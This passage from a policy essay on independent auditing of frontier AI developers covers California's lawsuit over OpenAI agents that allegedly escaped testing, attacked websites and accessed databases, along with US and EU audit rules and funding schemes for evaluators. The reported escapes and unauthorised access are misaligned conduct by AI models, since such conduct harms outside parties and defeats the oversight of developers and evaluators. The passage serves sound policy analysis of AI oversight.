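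OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His point about other labs may help against the nuisance claim if no developer yet knows how to prevent such escapes. It doesn't help much against the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said about its own safeguards.

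The second argument raises a problem for evaluators, because if reports that a company allowed outsiders to publish become evidence against it, other companies may allow less. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty and concealment as a reason for a larger one.

The state wants the court to change how OpenAI works, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but courts can count violations differently in a case about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

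California has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. They attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected politician, which may push him to be stricter.

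### The evaluators' place in the lawsuits

California draws on a public record to which outside researchers contributed. The complaint states that "OpenAI and third parties" have identified further attacks by the company's agents. According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint also says that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board. METR and Redwood's investigation gave the same figure. The state's count of 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, and NPR reports that it exceeds the number outside researchers have found independently. Investigators who see only the records a company chooses to show them would have trouble reaching such a total.

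California is suing OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 "Does", placeholders for parties it may identify later. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business that month. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites a false tip to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, among other incidents. Neither suit names an evaluator as a defendant, and the second omits Irregular even though it names Anthropic.

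This could change, as Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A case about the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would probably depend on what Anthropic's contract with Irregular said about internet access, and both sides would want Irregular's logs.

### Legal risks of publishing unwelcome results

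An evaluator can also get into legal trouble without harming any outsider. Many developers' terms of service forbid bypassing safety filters, which safety researchers often need to do. A company can enforce this rule by closing the account, without going to court. The image-generator company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how closely its software reproduced scenes from films.

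Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may use a database doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. A company can still sue, and because the policy was written for people who look for security flaws, it may not cover a researcher who studies bias or deception in a model.

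Defamation is a smaller risk for an honest evaluator, given the protection American courts gave Consumers Union. A company can get around that protection by suing over how the evaluator obtained the data. The social network X did this in 2023 after the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported on hate speech there. X accused the group of breaking its terms by collecting posts automatically. The group had to defend itself until a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish it for its speech.

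Evaluators invited by a developer face more legal risk from confidentiality agreements, because a true statement can breach one. A 2016 federal law protects individuals from trade-secret claims if they report a suspected crime or other violation to the government in confidence. It doesn't protect them if they publish the same information, and it gives little help to an evaluator who finds something dangerous but legal.

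### Safe harbours and their limits

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to promise two protections to researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to sue them. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts, and universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies.

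Criminals could pose as researchers to gain protection. Vetting researchers in advance would reduce this risk but would favour people at well-known institutions. Vetting them afterwards, during an appeal, would let more people take part, but the developer may already have interrupted their work. Independent reviewers are important in either case, because a developer that decides for itself what counts as good faith can withhold protection from its harshest critics.

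A voluntary promise also covers only the company's own claims. Even if Anthropic had promised never to sue Irregular, the three organisations could still have sued. A legal safe harbour could block their claims too, but outsiders would then bear the losses from a test they had not agreed to join. Lawmakers could instead protect evaluators who publish their findings, but keep them liable for damage their tests do to outsiders. That liability would also give evaluators a financial reason to check whether a machine is online before telling a model that it isn't.

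## Laws and proposals on who appoints and pays AI evaluators

Until 2026, no US law required a frontier AI developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has now passed such a law, and California has set rules for the auditors. Both states let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as companies do in financial auditing.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit.

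The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents that the developer redacted for publication. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what it removed and why. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

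The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act, which mainly means writing, publishing and following a safety framework. It doesn't have to include model testing, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no such standards detailed enough for AI developers. The act also doesn't specify how much confidence the audit should give, which the AI Assurance Levels could help to define.

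The rule on financial interests would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if Anthropic still owns Goodfire shares, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from doing so, because it doesn't cover stakes held by a developer's rival. It also doesn't mention free tokens or donors' shareholdings, or clearly forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of everyone who worked on the audit, which would reveal some of these ties.

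State officials have a right to see only the developer's redacted version of the report. This provision doesn't let them request the full version, even if they suspect that the developer removed an embarrassing finding rather than a trade secret. Illinois could fix this by adding one sentence, because the act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests.

### Rules for auditors in California

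Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

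California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, has the most detailed conflict rules. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law on its AI systems. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who worked on the same subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment would have broken the last rule if the assessment had been a covered audit.

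An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Lawmakers dropped that ban, so an auditor can now apply for a job at the company right after giving it a favourable report. The auditor's report to the company must list any material gaps in the auditor's access, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their own profession's standards. This could quickly increase the number of eligible evaluators, though few accountants know how to check whether a model is hiding its abilities.

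A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These verifiers may charge the companies they assess a market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must report changes in their funding every year. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system passed an audit, but passing isn't conclusive.

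### The EU code and the White House Accord

Fortune reported that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of developers' evaluation procedures. However, developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code accompanying the Act agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. One exception applies if a developer has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The field is so small that this could realistically happen, but a developer could also use the exception after offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

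The six companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 promised outside assessments and accepted that a law requiring them might later make sense, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the one-page accord is not legally enforceable and that the leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a test method.

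*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". That summary is fair because each company can decide what "independent" means, and OpenAI could count even Goodfire's work as independent.

The table compares the six texts. A dash means that the text has no specific rule.

| | Outside assessment | Payment | Conflicts | Access | Publication | Penalties |
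|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | yearly audit from 2028 | by the developer, whatever the result | no financial interest either way | all reasonably necessary material | redacted report | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1405 | not required | reasonable fee allowed | bans self-review and job talks | auditor reports gaps | report goes to the company | removal from register |
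| California SB 813 | voluntary | market rate, whatever the result | state to write criteria | – | verifier's methods and funding changes go to the state | loss of designation |
| New York RAISE Act | developer describes its practice | – | – | – | developer's framework | up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | required of signatories, with exceptions | free access to models | evaluator must be independent | must be adequate for the test | reports go to EU officials | none in the code, but fines under the AI Act |
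| White House Accord | promised | – | "independent", undefined | – | – | none |

Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws. California's SB 53 doesn't expressly bar such suits, and employees who work on safety can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What financial auditing changed after 2002

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts could therefore lose more than the audit fee. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying their own auditors but restricted the relationship in several ways:

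- An auditor may not sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems.
- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years.
- A firm can't audit a company if a top executive or finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- Independent directors on the company's audit committee hire, pay and oversee the auditor.
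- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years.

The ban on side services would suit AI. An evaluator who designed a developer's monitoring system has a reason to find that it works. AB 1405 already prohibits this kind of self-review, but only on the subject the evaluator worked on, so the same evaluator could still assess the developer's biological tests. A ban covering the whole company would rule out too many of the few qualified groups. But the narrower rule doesn't solve the problem seen at Andersen, because an evaluator may still go easy on a client that buys a lot of unrelated work from it. The Forum's September letter addresses this by barring other significant business with frontier AI companies.

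Requiring developers to rotate evaluators works less well. METR's list of risk assessments begins in March 2023, so a five-year limit would hardly have affected anyone yet, and a shorter limit would force developers to turn to less experienced evaluators. Rotation is also weak protection by itself, since plants in Gujarat had to change auditors every three years and the audits were still unreliable. Changing the lead evaluator every two or three years within the same organisation would be an easy way to bring in a fresh reader.

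The American cooling-off rule could backfire if applied to AI evaluators, because a developer could disqualify a strict evaluator for a year by hiring its lead researcher into a senior post. An accounting client can turn to at least three other large firms, but there may be only one group able to run a particular AI test. A better rule would restrict the individual, as AB 1405 does, and restore the ban on joining a company soon after auditing it, at least for the people who lead the audit.

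Giving directors the power to hire the evaluator would not require more evaluators. The White House Accord already calls for an independent board committee, but only to oversee the controls, receive reports and see that problems are fixed. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) recommends a structure like an audit committee to link AI companies with their outside assessors. Directors still have to serve the company's interests, but they have less reason than a product manager to want a quick approval before a launch.

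Inspecting the evaluators is the most useful rule to copy. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. He couldn't assign countries at random, but the result agrees with evidence from Gujarat that back-checks improve reporting.

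Bad auditing persists despite inspection. In 2023 the PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though it deliberately picks many risky ones. Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Still, an inspector of AI evaluators could learn a lot by rereading the transcripts from a few evaluations. California's agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint but doesn't have to inspect auditors routinely, and Illinois's act sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

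Under a rule older than the 2002 act, US companies must also announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI companies that change evaluators would make tester shopping much easier to see and would cost almost nothing.

### Random assignment from a common fund

None of these rules stops developers from choosing and paying their auditors. The Gujarat reforms stopped audited companies from doing so, and auditors there became much more truthful. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its act. Lawmakers could add the cost of the audits to that charge and let the state assign the auditors.

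An evaluator paid a flat fee gains little by pleasing a developer, unless its staff hope to work there. It might gain from publishing frightening reports if lawmakers respond by enlarging the fund. The scheme would also need back-checks, as in Gujarat, to catch evaluators who skip the work.

If developers can veto randomly assigned evaluators, they regain influence over who tests them. Suppose five evaluators qualify and one is known to be lenient. Random assignment gives the developer a 20% chance of getting the lenient one. If the developer can reject two of the others, the chance rises to 33%, and if it can reject all four, it is certain to get the lenient one. Developers would still have a fair objection to opening their systems to an evaluator they consider incompetent or untrustworthy, so somebody else should decide whether an objection is valid.

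Specialisation among evaluators is a harder problem, because a group that tests for biological risk may know little about testing for deception. The state could run a separate draw for each subject. Where only one group is competent, a draw would serve no purpose, but the common fund could still pay that group so that it doesn't depend on the developer for its fee.

Assigning evaluators by lottery can also make them complacent, since good work doesn't bring them more business. The fund could pay more to evaluators whose results are confirmed by a back-check, as the Gujarat researchers did in the second year of their study.

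American politics may be the largest obstacle to having an independent body assign AI evaluators. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complicated new securities, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never set up the system.

### Donors, endowments and industry pools

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's fee, but it depends on donors, who may want more or less alarming findings. *AI Governance* (2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, proposes protecting a research institution from all its funders with an endowment that the donor can't take back. The paper notes that the US AI Safety Institute was dismantled and repurposed in less than two years, and argues that industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards consensus.

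An endowment would let evaluators publish findings that displease everyone, but if it pays out 4% a year, it needs $25 of capital for every dollar of annual spending. The $71 million that METR raised in six months would support less than $3 million a year, far too little for several large assessments. An endowed evaluator could also become complacent, since nobody can withdraw the money if its work gets worse. Long grants from several donors would give an evaluator nearly as much freedom with much less capital, and the donors could still stop funding bad work.

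Companies could instead pay into an industry pool. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post, describes a proposal for a standards body from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would develop its tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and only later create tests independent of them. The post compares the proposed body to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Andrew Tuch, a law professor, read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that only 18 of those punished were investment bankers.

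A low count could mean that few bankers broke the rules, so it is weak evidence of leniency. The stronger argument against the Hassabis proposal is that developers would know enough about the tests to train for them. Developers can still help find broken questions, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed. The body could ask them to review sample questions and keep the real ones secret from the start.

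### Licensed private verifiers

In the best-known proposal for private regulation, the government sets safety goals and licenses competing organisations to check that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets* has a co-author who works at Anthropic. Fathom, a non-profit, turned a version of the idea into model legislation and was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

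Supporters argue that specialists can update technical standards faster than lawmakers can, and that competition will keep improving those standards. Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive made their case in the article *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Under most versions of the proposal, however, AI labs would still hire their own evaluators.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these verifiers to credit-rating agencies because developers could shop among them for a lenient one. An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, which would have made certification even more valuable. Lawmakers had removed that protection by September, so a certificate from a verifier with a poor reputation may now do little to help a developer in court.

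The usual safeguard against lax verifiers is that the government can revoke their licences. Weil objects that an agency able to judge the verifiers' work could have done much of it itself. He is right that the agency needs expertise, but checking a sample of assessments takes far fewer experts than doing them all. In Gujarat, for example, the back-checks covered a fifth of the readings.

Licensing without surprise checks can fail badly. The European system for medical devices relies on private certifiers that manufacturers choose and pay. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which French inspectors found in 2010 was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence.

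Weil reports that Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, while the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. If the bill passes, developers may be able to follow it instead of Illinois's SB 315, which allows the substitution only if the federal audit rules are equivalent or stricter.

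### Insurers who pay for mistakes

Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance and insurers to act as the verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a cheaper rival. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest information about electrical equipment. Germany's TÜV organisations have a similar origin. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

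Insurers could hire existing AI evaluators, who would then work for a client that loses money if they miss a problem. This incentive is imperfect because the insurer's sales staff may earn commission long before a claim arrives, and after an accident the insurer gains by showing that the developer broke the policy's conditions. Someone other than the insurer should therefore investigate serious accidents.

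The main difficulty is that an insurer can't lose more than it has promised to pay. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster, and its policy pays up to $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would save the insurer too little to justify paying for it.

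Weil accepts this limit. He would keep public oversight for extreme risks, and he would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that every developer should pay part of the cost of a disaster at any one of them, as American nuclear operators do. His best reply is that many precautions, such as stronger containment during tests, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. That holds for the Hugging Face attack, but it may not hold for a danger that has never produced a small insurance claim.

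A company can misjudge a risk even when it stands to lose a lot of its own money. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities through a subsidiary and badly underestimated the risk. It needed a government rescue of up to $182 billion.

Difficulty pricing AI risk need not prevent insurers from covering it. Weil notes that insurers covered satellites before satellites had a loss history, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Policies usually last a year, so an insurer could reassess a developer whenever the developer starts a major training run.

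### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money or goodwill if the law guarantees its funding and access. It faces pressure from politicians instead. A minister courting investment would welcome a mild report, while an agency asking for a bigger budget might prefer a worrying one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory tests by CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. A government could therefore weaken oversight just by leaving CAISI short of staff. The plan relies on a new market of private assessors for other work, but the paper suggests that a government service could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs.

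The small number of AI labs is a good argument for a public evaluator. A few dozen experts could examine five companies in depth, whereas training inspectors for thousands of factories takes years. Multi-year funding and a duty to publish conclusions would protect the experts from political pressure, but a new administration could still change the evaluator's purpose, as happened with the US AI Safety Institute. In that case, private evaluators with their own right of access would provide a second source of information.

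### Trade secrets and jobs with rivals

All these arrangements require developers to show outsiders material that a competitor would like to have. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy or keep anything. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding, and an inspector will have few records to check. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. A developer could protect its secrets and still preserve the evidence by storing a sealed copy of the auditor's working papers that it can't alter, and opening it only for an inspector or a court.

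Developers also worry that an evaluator will learn how they train their models and then join a rival. AB 1405 doesn't address this, because its ban on discussing employment covers only the audited company. Trade-secret law still applies, but it is hard to prove what someone took with them in memory. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

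Evaluators could take a developer's secrets to a rival, but developers already face this risk from their own researchers, who often move to rivals and know far more detail. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. A developer can reduce the extra risk by giving each evaluator only the files they need for their question. Evaluators could also agree to a paid notice period of several months, during which they finish their reports and see no new secrets. Either measure would protect a developer better than turning evaluators away, since its own staff would still be free to leave.
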